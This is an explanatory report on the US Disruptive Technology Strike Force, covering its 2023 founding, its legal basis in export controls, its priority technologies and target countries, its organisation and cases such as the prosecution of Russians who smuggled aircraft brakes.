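# The US Disruptive Technology Strike Force: Its Founding in February 2023 and Its Mandate

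## The launch in February 2023 and the reasons given for it

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint effort of the US Departments of Justice and Commerce to keep hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. Its prosecutors and agents try to do this chiefly by enforcing export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, users or uses without a government licence. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, the second-ranking official at the Justice Department, announced the strike force in London on 16 February 2023. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), which handles espionage, terrorism, sanctions and export-control prosecutions, led it jointly with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes and enforces the export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian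 and military uses, and issues the licences to export them.

The launch created no new crimes or penalties. The Strike Force had to rely on existing laws and on how well two departments could combine their different powers.

### The law behind it

Congress set up the first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how Congress later let the governing statutes lapse repeatedly, while presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. This arrangement lasted, with one ten-month break, from 1994 until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018. ECRA has no expiry date, and BIS implements it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

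Sanctions overlap with export controls. The Treasury administers sanctions, which prohibit dealings with designated countries, companies or people. Export controls apply to the movement of particular goods, software and technology, as three Pryor Cashman lawyers explain in the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’* (2025). An American company may therefore be free to sell a foreign customer one product but need a licence to sell them another.

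To find out whether a licence is necessary, an exporter has to answer four questions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) sets out in plain terms:

- What is the item? BIS gives sensitive items a classification number on its Commerce Control List. Anything under its jurisdiction but off the list falls into a residual category called EAR99.
- Where is it going? The exporter compares the classification number with a chart of countries.
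- Who will receive it? Some parties may not receive American exports at all. Others, including those on BIS's Entity List of foreign parties, may receive them only under a special licence.
- What will the recipient do with it? The rules prohibit some end uses and restrict others.

The rules on recipient and use give the system much of its reach, because even a low-technology consumer product can need a licence if the buyer or purpose is suspect. Releasing know-how or unencrypted source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, as Fergusson and colleagues point out, which is how laboratories and universities come under the rules.

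A violation can lead to a criminal case, an administrative case or both. Only the Justice Department can prosecute. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls makes it a crime to wilfully break the rules, or to wilfully attempt or conspire to do so. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A convicted person also forfeits the goods involved and the proceeds.

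The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brings administrative cases itself and need not prove wilfulness, although it treats wilful conduct as a reason for a heavier penalty. According to its *Penalties* page, the maximum fine in January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. Such an order bars the company from every transaction subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from taking part in those transactions with it. This may harm a business that depends on American parts far more than a fine would. When BIS sees a violation under way or about to happen, it can issue a Temporary Denial Order without first giving the company a hearing. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

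While a case is still open, investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often have to choose whether to close the file, send a warning letter, start an administrative case or refer the matter to the Justice Department. Under BIS's penalty guidance, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, a referral does not rule out a civil penalty for the same conduct. The practical argument for a joint body is that the two agencies have different powers. BIS agents may carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests, but they need a federal prosecutor to put anyone on trial. Prosecutors cannot issue a denial order, which may be the only effective sanction against a buyer in a country that will not extradite him.

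### The year before the launch

The enforcement agencies took on two new sets of rules in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February, the United States and its allies imposed sweeping sanctions and export restrictions. Within a week of the invasion, Attorney General Merrick Garland founded Task Force KleptoCapture, a team of prosecutors and agents, to enforce the measures against Russia. According to the Justice Department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Launch of Task Force KleptoCapture*, a veteran corruption prosecutor from New York led it from Monaco's office. NSD and the Criminal Division each supplied a deputy director, and the agents came from the FBI, the Secret Service, Homeland Security Investigations and the criminal arm of the IRS, among others.

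KleptoCapture was an obvious model for the Strike Force. Garland's plan for KleptoCapture relied on data analytics, foreign intelligence and information from private companies, and Monaco promised all three again a year later. But KleptoCapture dealt only with Russia, and much of its work was seizing the property of sanctioned Russians. Its announcement also listed no Commerce Department agency as a member. The Strike Force applied the same interagency method to technology and several adversaries, with BIS as an equal co-leader. It continued after Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded KleptoCapture in February 2025.

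The other new rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 7 October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer components and the equipment for making advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) sets the threshold for logic chips, which do the calculating in a computer, at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with separate thresholds for two kinds of memory chip. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories making chips this advanced faced a presumption of refusal, while BIS judged those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. Americans also needed a licence to support the work of certain factories.

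BIS gave three reasons: China used such chips to build advanced weapons, to make military decisions faster and more accurately, and to commit human rights abuses. The press release that launched the Strike Force four months later repeated these concerns in nearly the same words. Matthew Axelrod, who would become one of the Strike Force's two leaders, also announced in October that BIS would act against foreign companies whose governments blocked American inspectors from checking where goods had ended up.

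These controls were part of a longer effort. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it began in 2018, when the first Trump administration started to focus on individual firms such as Huawei, and the Biden administration later added limits on whole classes of technology. Some of these limits have since been relaxed. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS began to review sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In early 2023, though, the chip rules were new and strict, and smugglers had many restrictions to evade.

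The strike force also had an awkward precedent in the "China Initiative", which the Justice Department ran under the first Trump administration to combat espionage and the theft of intellectual property. Critics argued that the initiative fuelled racism by pursuing university professors over undisclosed financial ties to China, and the Biden administration dropped the name and changed the focus, according to a Reuters report in VOA's *US 'Disruptive Technology' Strike Force to Target National Security Threats*. The department kept bringing cases involving China. Monaco did not mention the initiative in her London speech, but the criticism of it may explain why officials named the new effort after a kind of technology.

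### The speech at Chatham House

Monaco gave the speech on her way to the Munich Security Conference, a week before the first anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The evening before, she had attended an embassy reception celebrating British and American work on sanctions against Russia, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco’s Trip to London*. At Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, she appeared with her former colleagues Sir Peter Westmacott, once British ambassador in Washington, and Paddy McGuinness, a former British deputy national security adviser.

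*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Disruptive Technologies*, the prepared text of Monaco's speech, began with cyberattacks by states and criminal groups working together against hospitals, schools and critical infrastructure. Her example of a good response was the Cyclops Blink operation of 2022, in which American and British authorities disabled a network of hijacked devices controlled by Russian military intelligence before Russia could use it in an attack. The case mattered to her argument because the authorities had used law-enforcement powers to prevent harm as well as to punish it.

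She then discussed what she called the weaponisation of data. Under China's doctrine of civil-military fusion, she said, Chinese companies must share any advance of military value with the state, and Chinese law requires any company doing business in China to give the government access to its data. Artificial intelligence, she said, would make large collections of personal data more useful to such a government, so data taken today could later cause damage in ways nobody yet foresaw.

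She turned to the abuse of disruptive technology only after this. She defined such technology as "innovations fueling the next generation of military and national security capabilities." She said autocratic governments wanted it for surveillance, repression and strategic dominance, and would get it by hacking, evading sanctions or buying into the companies that made it.

Against this last threat Monaco listed three tools:

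- The government already screened foreign investment in American companies through an interagency committee, CFIUS. Monaco said that the committee dated from an age of physical assets and now had to look harder at deals involving data, software and algorithms.
- It was exploring how to monitor American investment flowing outwards, so that American money did not pay for an adversary's military technology. President Biden acted on this idea later in 2023 with an executive order on investment in Chinese chips and AI, which the Congressional Research Service also covers.
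- It had export controls, including the October chip rules. Monaco promised that her prosecutors would enforce them vigorously.

Monaco announced the Strike Force directly after that promise, with the words "That's why, today." Her speech ranged over hacking, personal data and investment, but she presented the Strike Force as an answer to a much smaller problem, the enforcement of export law. The long account of threats explains why the administration thought technology worth guarding, but it is a poor guide to the Strike Force's job. The joint press release, the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, lists planned work that starts with criminal violations of export laws and administrative enforcement of export controls. Neither investment screening nor ransomware appears.

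Monaco said the Strike Force would use intelligence and data analysis to find smugglers. She said it would also go beyond enforcement by working with companies to harden supply chains and give early warning of threats to assets such as semiconductors. Early warning was the more ambitious promise, because prosecutors normally act after a crime.

Monaco announced the strike force in London on behalf of the Justice Department. In the departments' joint release, Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves stressed BIS's coordination with Justice and said the strike force would strengthen a "shared national security priority."

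### How the audience and the press responded

Westmacott liked the word "strike" because it suggested initiative to him, and he predicted headlines. He asked how Britain would fit in. According to Chatham House's transcript, Monaco answered that she wanted to bring together prosecutors from across the country and specialists in the technologies at risk, and to work with intelligence agencies and foreign partners on the supply chains that smugglers misuse. She said sanctions on Russia had worked only because allies enforced them together.

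McGuinness welcomed the idea but saw a danger in it. He said governments still spent most of their time on technologies already in wide use, such as 5G networks and social media. In office, he had most wanted to know which risks were emerging, and he thought the Strike Force had some potential to help with that. But he worried that a discussion about particular technologies would turn into one about the hostile state as a whole. In that case, the economic cost would be "not just the baby with the bathwater, I'd argue the bath itself." He wanted people who truly understood a given technology to deal with the specific problem it posed.

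Westmacott also asked whether controls might push other countries to develop their own technology, beyond anyone's oversight, and damage the trading system. He noted that trade between the United States and China had just reached $700 billion a year. Monaco agreed that the risk was real but said the acquisitions that worried her were those in which an adversary took American technology to build its own. Her reply addresses theft better than it addresses his concern about controls, because a country cut off from American chips has a reason to make its own whether or not it was stealing before. Fergusson and colleagues add that where foreign suppliers offer the same goods, controls can fail and American firms can lose business.

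She conceded more on proportion. She said limits on outbound investment should cover very specific sectors, such as semiconductors and quantum computing, and should not apply "a broad brush." McGuinness then asked how governments could explain this to business without a "broad deadening effect". She answered that governments should talk to companies more and better, and explain both the concerns and the reasons for them, because companies wanted certainty and clarity. She called the approach a "small yard, tall fence", meaning strict protection for a few things. The principle is sensible, but her example came from investment policy, and she did not say how the Strike Force would choose its cases.

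Joyce Hakmeh of Chatham House asked whether the strike force would also pursue threats from allied countries, after press reports about an Israeli company interfering in elections. Monaco said adversaries came first, because the Justice Department's first job was to enforce the law and the relevant export restrictions applied to specific countries. She suggested to a questioner from the telecommunications industry that the financial reports companies already file with the Treasury could help investigators spot people evading the controls.

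Much of the press coverage was as broad as Monaco's speech. Reuters reported her remark that she did not use TikTok and would not advise anyone to. CyberScoop's *US government launches ‘strike force’ to combat Chinese and Russian technology threats* presented the new body as a response to foreign investment, data acquisition and cyberattacks, a much broader scope than the departments had set out. Nextgov's *DOJ Launches Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023) also reported all three of the threats Monaco named as background to the launch. Courthouse News' *Eyeing spies in the sky, US launches strike force to safeguard intel* linked the launch to the Chinese spy balloon and to three unidentified objects that fighter jets had since shot down over North America, although Monaco had mentioned balloons only in passing.

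Lindsay Gorman, who studied emerging technology at the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that she saw a "rarely-seen depth of interagency focus" and hoped the effort would close gaps in the enforcement of export controls. She thought the difficulty would lie in building the technical capacity for data analysis across the departments, on which Monaco's promise of early warning largely rested. The law firm Steptoe observed in its *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Year in Review* that the scope of "disruptive technologies" was not clearly defined, which left companies unsure how narrow the range of targeted technologies would be.

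## The technologies and countries the mandate covers

When the departments launched the Strike Force, they gave five examples of the technology they wanted to protect: supercomputers up to the exascale class, artificial intelligence, the equipment and materials used in advanced manufacturing, quantum computing, and biosciences. The Justice Department introduced them with the word "including" in the joint release, so the list was open-ended. The department described the danger just as loosely, saying that an adversary might use such technology to improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, make military or intelligence decisions faster and more accurate, break other countries' encryption and build unbreakable encryption of its own, or carry out mass surveillance.

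Nobody at the launch said which technology served which purpose. Some of these links are easy to work out, and officials described others in later speeches.

- Supercomputers link thousands of processors so that they can work on one enormous calculation. An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion operations a second. Weapons designers can use such machines to simulate a warhead or a missile in flight, which reduces the need for physical tests.
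- Artificial intelligence covers software that learns from large amounts of data to recognise faces, predict events or write text. It is the obvious candidate for faster military decisions, and for surveillance. Matthew Olsen, who headed NSD and led the Strike Force with Axelrod, said in April 2024 that China was often behind the theft of AI technology. Such tools could help a government silence its critics, including dissidents living abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's text of his speech.
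- Advanced manufacturing equipment and materials include machine tools that cut metal to very fine tolerances and heat-resistant graphite for missile parts. The departments attached no particular use to them, but a country that can design a weapon still has to build it. Axelrod's deputy, Kevin Kurland (2024), told a Senate committee that machine tools were among the technologies his agents were targeting.
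- Quantum computers exploit the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines can. The feared use is codebreaking. Axelrod (2023), in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, said experts expected the first country with a good enough machine to break all existing encryption and to make its own unbreakable.
- Biosciences is the vaguest entry. Axelrod, in *Axelrod Updates Academic Research Efforts at BIS*, gave the example of brain control interfaces, devices that let a person operate a machine with brain signals, and described the aim as enhancing human performance. That fits none of the uses in the release very well. He mentioned dangerous pathogens in the same speech, but only to warn universities about ordinary licensing mistakes.

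Axelrod overstated the quantum threat. Known quantum methods mainly endanger the public-key systems that computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published replacements in 2024. Other kinds of encryption are much less vulnerable. Officials still had a serious reason to worry, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a powerful enough quantum computer.

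### How the official lists differ

The most surprising omission from the release is semiconductors, which Monaco gave as her example of a critical asset in London the same day. The omission probably made little difference, because supercomputers and AI systems run on advanced chips, and chipmaking machinery would ordinarily count as advanced manufacturing equipment. Axelrod added advanced semiconductors by name three weeks later, on 8 March 2023, at a seminar on the security of academic research.

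In the same speech he added hypersonics, which neither launch text mentions. Hypersonic missiles and aircraft fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and those that can manoeuvre in flight are very hard to shoot down. His speech appears to be the earliest official statement to make hypersonics a Strike Force priority. Olsen repeated it in April 2024, and that December Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, gave hypersonics as one of only three examples.

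| Date | Source | Technologies named |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | Justice Department, founding release | Supercomputing and exascale computing, AI, advanced manufacturing equipment and materials, quantum computing, biosciences |
| 8 March 2023 | Axelrod, academic seminar | Advanced semiconductors, supercomputing, quantum computing, hypersonics, biosciences |
| 26 July 2023 | Axelrod, export-control conference | Hypersonics, quantum computing, AI |
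| January 2024 | Kurland, Senate testimony | AI, supercomputers, quantum computing, electronics for missiles and drones, machine tools |
| 25 April 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice, Olsen's speech | AI, semiconductors, quantum, hypersonics, advanced computing, biosciences |
| 9 December 2024 | Axelrod, lawyers' conference | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors, hypersonics |

Quantum technology is the only field on all six lists. Some of the differences arose because the speakers were addressing different subjects. Axelrod told the academic seminar about fields in which universities did important development work, while Kurland was describing the priorities of BIS's whole enforcement arm. But this doesn't explain why Axelrod left out AI, since universities do a great deal of AI research. The speakers seem to have been picking examples. Axelrod said in December 2024 that BIS kept an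 internal list of the items that worried it most and that the list included the Strike Force's priority technologies, but he did not read it out.

### A priority list without legal force

The law firm Hughes Hubbard's note *DOJ and Commerce Announce New Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023) points out that the term "disruptive technologies" had no earlier formal use in American export controls. In ECRA, Congress had told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need new controls. The Strike Force's work was separate from that effort, and officials were still struggling to define the category in 2023.

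Calling a technology disruptive therefore does not change who may export it. An exporter must still check the item, destination, recipient and use against the EAR. A laboratory instrument used in quantum research may need no licence for most customers, while a seller can be imprisoned for supplying an ordinary aircraft part to a Russian airline.

Prosecutors can also bring charges outside export law. Steptoe found that only two of the Strike Force's first five criminal cases included a charge under ECRA. In the others, prosecutors relied on offences such as smuggling, wire fraud, sanctions violations and the theft of trade secrets. An engineer who steals source code for a foreign competitor commits a crime whether or not the code needed an export licence. The mandate is therefore wider than the launch material's emphasis on export controls would suggest.

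The lists help officials decide where to look. Axelrod said in December 2024 that BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts, against more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021, so every investigation it opened meant giving up another. Prosecutors also had to choose which cases to concentrate on. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023), Axelrod thought the Strike Force was helping them do so and sending them "a strong demand signal" from headquarters.

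BIS also began requiring its managers to show how many of their cases involved a priority technology, a priority end user such as a hostile army, or a priority end use such as weapons of mass destruction. Axelrod reported that the share of cases meeting at least one of these tests rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year. A shipment of simple electronics to the Russian army would count, so the figure doesn't show how many cases concerned advanced technology.

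The loose term let officials add hypersonics in three weeks without writing a regulation. It also left companies with less of the certainty that Monaco had acknowledged they wanted. This drawback was fairly small, because a company whose technology fell under the term faced closer scrutiny but no new prohibition.

### AI moves to the top

Strike Force members met in Phoenix on 7 and 8 February 2024 to mark their first year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*. In *Deputy Attorney General Monaco Delivers Virtual Remarks at Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, Monaco praised their arrests and denial orders and did not mention AI. A week later, in a speech at Oxford on 14 February, she called AI "the ultimate disruptive technology" and said the Strike Force would put it "at the very top of its enforcement priority list"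 (*Deputy U.S. Attorney General Lisa Monaco Speaks on the Promise and Peril*).

Monaco mentioned the Strike Force in only a few sentences of the speech. She spoke mostly about elections, crime and the Justice Department's own use of AI, from tracing the source of opioids to sorting the million or more tips the public sends the FBI each year. She argued that existing law would cover most misuse, and cited Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who said in 1996 that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. Price fixing with AI was still price fixing, she said, and prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI had made a crime much more dangerous, as they already did for crimes involving guns.

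That sentencing policy was for people who use AI to commit crimes, while the Strike Force's job was to catch people who smuggle or steal the technology itself. Monaco gave the Strike Force a priority but no new powers. She did not say whether she meant chips, software or trade secrets, which investigators have to pursue differently. A customs officer can stop a chip, but an employee can email source code out of the country, and the case against him may depend entirely on trade-secret law.

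The Strike Force acted on the new priority in March 2024, when it indicted three people in two cases over the alleged theft of trade secrets on electric vehicles and AI, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). It also nominated more than 20 parties to the Entity List for their part in China's AI and quantum programmes, Axelrod reported in a speech that December. However, AI was not among the three examples he gave in the same speech. He may have felt that advanced semiconductors covered the most important part of AI, the chips. In February 2026, New Kerala reported that American enforcement officials had acknowledged to Congress that smugglers were still getting advanced AI chips out of the country.

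### Why these four states

The departments named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea in the founding release, again as examples. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2023 also began with these four countries. Axelrod (2023), in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, told a House subcommittee that the first such assessment, in 2006, had opened with terrorism and did not get to Russia until page 16 or China until page 20. In the 2023 edition, the agencies described China as a near-peer competitor that was increasingly trying to change global norms, and Russia as the aggressor in a war for territory. They expected Iran to remain "a regional menace" and North Korea to expand its weapons of mass destruction.

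Olsen gave more concrete reasons in April 2024. He said Russia wanted technology to improve its cruise missiles' communications and its electronic weapons, whose effects he had seen in Kyiv. Iran, he said, passed missiles and drones on to militant groups and other states. He said little about North Korea, and officials often left it out. Axelrod, for example, described the Strike Force to Congress as a defence against "China, Russia, and Iran". He said these countries' procurement networks accounted for the 16 cases it had charged by April 2024.

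The list of technologies matters far more for China than for the other three countries. The United States embargoes almost all trade with Iran and North Korea, and since 2022 it has banned a wide range of exports to Russia. Prosecutors can therefore bring cases over ordinary goods sent to those countries. Most trade with China is legal, so whether an export breaks the law depends largely on what the item is, who is buying it and why.

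### Allies and self-reliance

Monaco told Joyce Hakmeh that the legal reason for focusing on adversaries more than allies was that export restrictions apply to specific countries. She also said the United States had a level of trust and openness with its allies that it lacked with adversaries. According to Chatham House's transcript, another member of the audience then asked whether Washington was "turning a blind eye" to friendly governments in the Middle East that used private companies for hacking. Monaco said export controls dealt with adversary nations, then turned to the American government's own purchases of commercial data and did not return to the friendly governments.

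Monaco's legal argument was incomplete. BIS can put a foreign party on the Entity List for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, as Axelrod explained in July 2023, and that test does not depend on the party's home country. BIS later listed 16 addresses in Hong Kong and in Turkey, a NATO ally, because they housed shell companies that had diverted more than $130 million of high-priority goods to Russia. BIS therefore acts against firms in allied countries when they supply an adversary. An ally that misuses technology for its own purposes falls outside the Strike Force's priorities, and Monaco's argument would have been stronger if she had defended that as a choice.

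Sir Peter Westmacott asked whether controls would push rivals to develop their own technology, and Monaco answered mainly by talking about theft. Good enforcement may add to the pressure on rivals, because it makes smuggled goods scarcer and more expensive.

Axelrod spoke more frankly about the limits of controls in July 2023, when he quoted a former BIS chief who compared controls imposed by one country alone to damming half a river. Steptoe doubted that most allies would ever adopt controls as strict as the American ones, and thought that no amount of prosecution would win a race in AI or quantum computing. Catching smugglers is still worthwhile if it delays rivals. The length of the delay depends largely on foreign governments and the officials who write the controls, and the Strike Force has little influence over either.

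### The comparison with the China Initiative

The Justice Department had ended the China Initiative in February 2022, a year before the strike force launched. Hughes Hubbard did not name the initiative, but it listed policing technology transfers to China "while respecting civil rights" among the unsolved problems of export enforcement. The four-country mandate answers part of the old complaint about the initiative, because the strike force's name does not single out one country. Export charges also depend on what a person sent, where and with what intent, whereas the cases that had angered universities depended on what professors had disclosed about their finances.

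Listing more countries does not determine whom agents will suspect, however. Axelrod told the academic seminar in March 2023 that the Strike Force would protect cutting-edge research from misappropriation, and that American universities' openness made them an inviting target. Agents looking for technology transfers from laboratories to China will inevitably question researchers with Chinese colleagues, employers or relatives. Whether they avoid the mistakes of the China Initiative depends on what evidence they require before opening a case, which neither Monaco nor the joint release addressed.

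## How the Strike Force is led, organised and run

The founding release named Matthew Olsen, the Assistant Attorney General in charge of NSD, and Matthew Axelrod, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement at BIS, as the Strike Force's leaders. Each kept his own staff and legal powers, and neither could give the other orders.

Olsen could prosecute suspects through his division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, whose trial attorneys work with the prosecutors in each federal district. They can seek warrants, indictments and extradition, and add charges from outside export law, such as money laundering. Axelrod could issue Temporary Denial Orders without a judge, signing them himself at the request of his own agents, and his office ran the inspections of foreign buyers. He could not send anyone to prison without Olsen, who in turn needed BIS's licensing records and specialists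 because a prosecutor in an export case usually has to prove that the item required a licence and that the defendant did not have one.

### The members and their cities

Insurance Journal (2023) noted that Monaco gave few details in February 2023 about how the Strike Force would be organised. Axelrod supplied them later that year in a speech published on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website. Each of the 14 local cells had at least one federal prosecutor and one agent each from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates smuggling and other cross-border crime. A group of analysts from several agencies supported the cells from Washington.

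Every cell belongs to a U.S. Attorney's Office. The first 14 offices covered 12 metropolitan regions: Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Phoenix, Portland (Oregon), San Jose and Washington. New York and Washington had two offices each, because federal district lines divide both regions.

The departments did not explain in the release why they chose these cities. Axelrod told the academic seminar in March 2023 that the Strike Force would concentrate on places where it could protect cutting-edge research, according to WTTL, and the Pryor Cashman lawyers in the New York Law Journal described the regions as known for high-tech industry. These descriptions clearly fit San Jose and Boston. They also fit Phoenix, which Axelrod chose for BIS's ninth full field office because chipmaking was growing there, as JD Supra reported. They fit Miami less well. The departments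 probably chose Miami more for its busy port and airport, since smugglers need freight companies as well as suppliers.

### The seven lines of work

The Justice Department listed seven lines of work in the joint release. Officials have since given examples of most of them.

- The cells investigate and prosecute criminal violations of export laws, usually with help from NSD.
- BIS strengthens administrative enforcement, chiefly through denial orders.
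- Members build partnerships with companies, which are often the first to see a suspicious order. In the first year they held outreach events in Boston, Houston and Phoenix and toured the country's largest and third-largest commercial ports, according to the Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024).
- They work with foreign governments. Olsen and Axelrod went to Kyiv in the autumn of 2023 and visited a forensic institute that keeps drones and electronic parts recovered from the battlefield. Investigators can sometimes trace such parts back to an American seller.
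- Analysts use data and intelligence from all available sources to start investigations and develop them.
- Headquarters trains the field offices. The first day of the Phoenix summit in February 2024 was for law enforcement only, with case studies, briefings on new technologies and a report from each cell, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.
- The Strike Force is supposed to build closer links with the intelligence agencies. Officials have disclosed very little about this work. The FBI is the only founding member that is widely known as an intelligence agency as well as a police force.

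### From a lead to a decision

When he announced the first cases in May 2023, Olsen said the Washington analysts look for gaps in enforcement and help set priorities (*Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*). He did not explain their methods.

Many leads come from end-use checks, in which a BIS officer visits a foreign customer to see whether it is a genuine business and still has the goods. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), BIS responds to a bad result by putting the customer on an internal watch list, so that officials look harder at later licence applications, and by sending agents from the nearest field office to ask the American exporter what it knew. BIS may also name the customer publicly on the Entity List or on the Unverified List, which covers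 parties whose honesty it could not confirm.

The next step depends largely on who the suspect is and where he lives. An indictment works best against someone police can arrest. A Temporary Denial Order requires only evidence that a violation is imminent. Under the regulations, a violation can be imminent "either in time or degree of likelihood", so BIS can rely on a record of deliberate, secret violations without knowing when the next shipment will leave.

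The Entity List suits foreign companies that are likely to remain a problem for years. A committee of several departments votes on each addition, so the Strike Force can nominate a company but cannot list it alone. Monaco said in February 2024 that information from Strike Force investigations had also led to Treasury sanctions. Officials can use several of these measures at once, as they did in one of the first five cases.

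### United States v. Patsulya

Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin, two Russians living near Miami, began seeking orders from Russian airlines in May 2022, three months after the United States restricted the airlines' supply of parts. They mainly wanted a carbon disc brake for the Boeing 737. BIS let exporters send this brake to most countries without a licence, but had required one for shipments to Russia since February 2022.

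The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2023) reconstructs the scheme from emails and invoices. In August 2022 the Russian airline Smartavia sent Patsulya proof that it had paid $515,000 for five brakes. The next month he and Besedin travelled to Arizona to buy brakes from an American company. They told the company, in person and on signed forms, that the parts were going to Turkey.

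On 29 November 2022, BIS agents detained two brakes bound for Intermodal Maldives, a freight company. After a freight forwarder warned Besedin of problems with the Maldives route, he changed the destination of another shipment to Turkey, and the agents detained it on 3 January 2023. On 22 February, six days after the Strike Force launched, BIS did an end-use check at Intermodal. Officers asked about five shipments and learned that four had gone to Russia, but they could not establish where the fifth went. In April, Patsulya and Besedin were still emailing BIS agents to ask for their brakes back.

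Agents arrested both men on 11 May, according to KTAR's *2 Russian nationals arrested in Arizona as part of sensitive technology crackdown* (2023). On 16 May the Justice Department unsealed a four-count indictment in Arizona, and Axelrod signed a Temporary Denial Order. The order covered the two men, Smartavia, Intermodal and the men's company, MIC P&I, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Takes Action Against Companies and Individuals for Attempting to Divert Electronics*.

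The order let the government act against two foreign companies that the indictment did not charge. It allowed work for Smartavia that was needed for flight safety, if BIS authorised it. But the order's practical effect was limited. Patsulya had discussed selling parts to two other Russian airlines, Rossiya and Pobeda, when they were already under denial orders. Such orders alert honest suppliers and let prosecutors charge a further violation, but they can't stop a determined smuggler who lies about his customer.

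The case involved all the agencies in the original cell. The Phoenix offices of BIS and the FBI led the investigation, with help from HSI, BIS's Boston office, the FBI in Miami, customs officers and the U.S. Marshals. An Arizona prosecutor and an NSD trial attorney handled it in court. The men pleaded guilty in April 2024 to conspiring to violate ECRA, and Patsulya also admitted conspiring to launder money. Russian airlines had sent at least $4.58 million to his company's American accounts through Turkish banks, according to the Justice Department's *Russian Nationals Admit to Illegally Sending Controlled Aviation Technology to Russia*.

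Besedin received two years in prison in December 2024. On 2 April 2025 Judge Dominic Lanza sentenced Patsulya to 70 months after finding that he had organised and led the conspiracy. Patsulya also had to forfeit assets worth the full $4.58 million, including a luxury car and a boat, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Export Control Evasion Scheme Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison*.

Gary Restaino, then the U.S. Attorney in Arizona, called the case "a textbook example" of how a collaborative strike force can work. The agencies did cooperate, but BIS agents had stopped the first brakes eleven weeks before the Strike Force existed. In May 2023, Axelrod acknowledged that the government had been working on all the first cases long before the launch, Export Compliance Daily reported. When officials gave credit for this case, they named field offices but not the Washington analysts.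 The Strike Force probably helped most at the end, by giving the case priority and timing the indictment and the denial order to appear together.

### Growth in 2024

Olsen and Axelrod announced the first expansion at the Phoenix summit. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the Defense Department, joined as the fifth member agency to help protect the defence industry's technology. The Strike Force also added teams in three more federal districts, covering western Texas, southern Georgia and eastern North Carolina.

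This time the Justice Department said it had chosen the locations to match those of critical technology industries. The Texas district includes Austin, a centre of chip design and manufacturing. The Georgia district includes Savannah, whose large container port may have been just as important in the choice. Officials have since put the number of cells at either 15 or 17, probably because some count metropolitan regions and others count prosecutors' offices.

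Agencies that are not formal members also join individual cases. The New York Law Journal article notes that NASA's inspector general and Customs and Border Protection worked on prosecutions that the Strike Force announced in September 2024.

The foreign partnerships became more formal in April 2024, when American, Japanese and South Korean officials met in Washington to launch the Disruptive Technology Protection Network. President Biden and the leaders of the other two countries had agreed at Camp David the previous August to cooperate more closely on law enforcement. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks* that the network was meant to help their enforcement agencies share information and coordinate their work. Japan and South Korea were sensible partners because both make advanced chips or the equipment and materials for them, and a buyer whom American agents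 turn away may try to buy there instead.

In U.S. Department of Justice remarks at the same meeting, Olsen described the network in similar terms. Neither he nor Monaco announced a shared budget, permanent staff or joint investigations. The network therefore began as an agreement to exchange information and methods, and its value depends on how much the three governments tell one another about open cases.

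### Money, staff and what the reviewers found

The departments announced no new money, staff or legal powers when they launched the Strike Force. In a December 2024 speech published on the Bureau of Industry and Security website, Axelrod presented it as a way to get the most from "finite resources". This suggests the agencies mainly reassigned existing staff.

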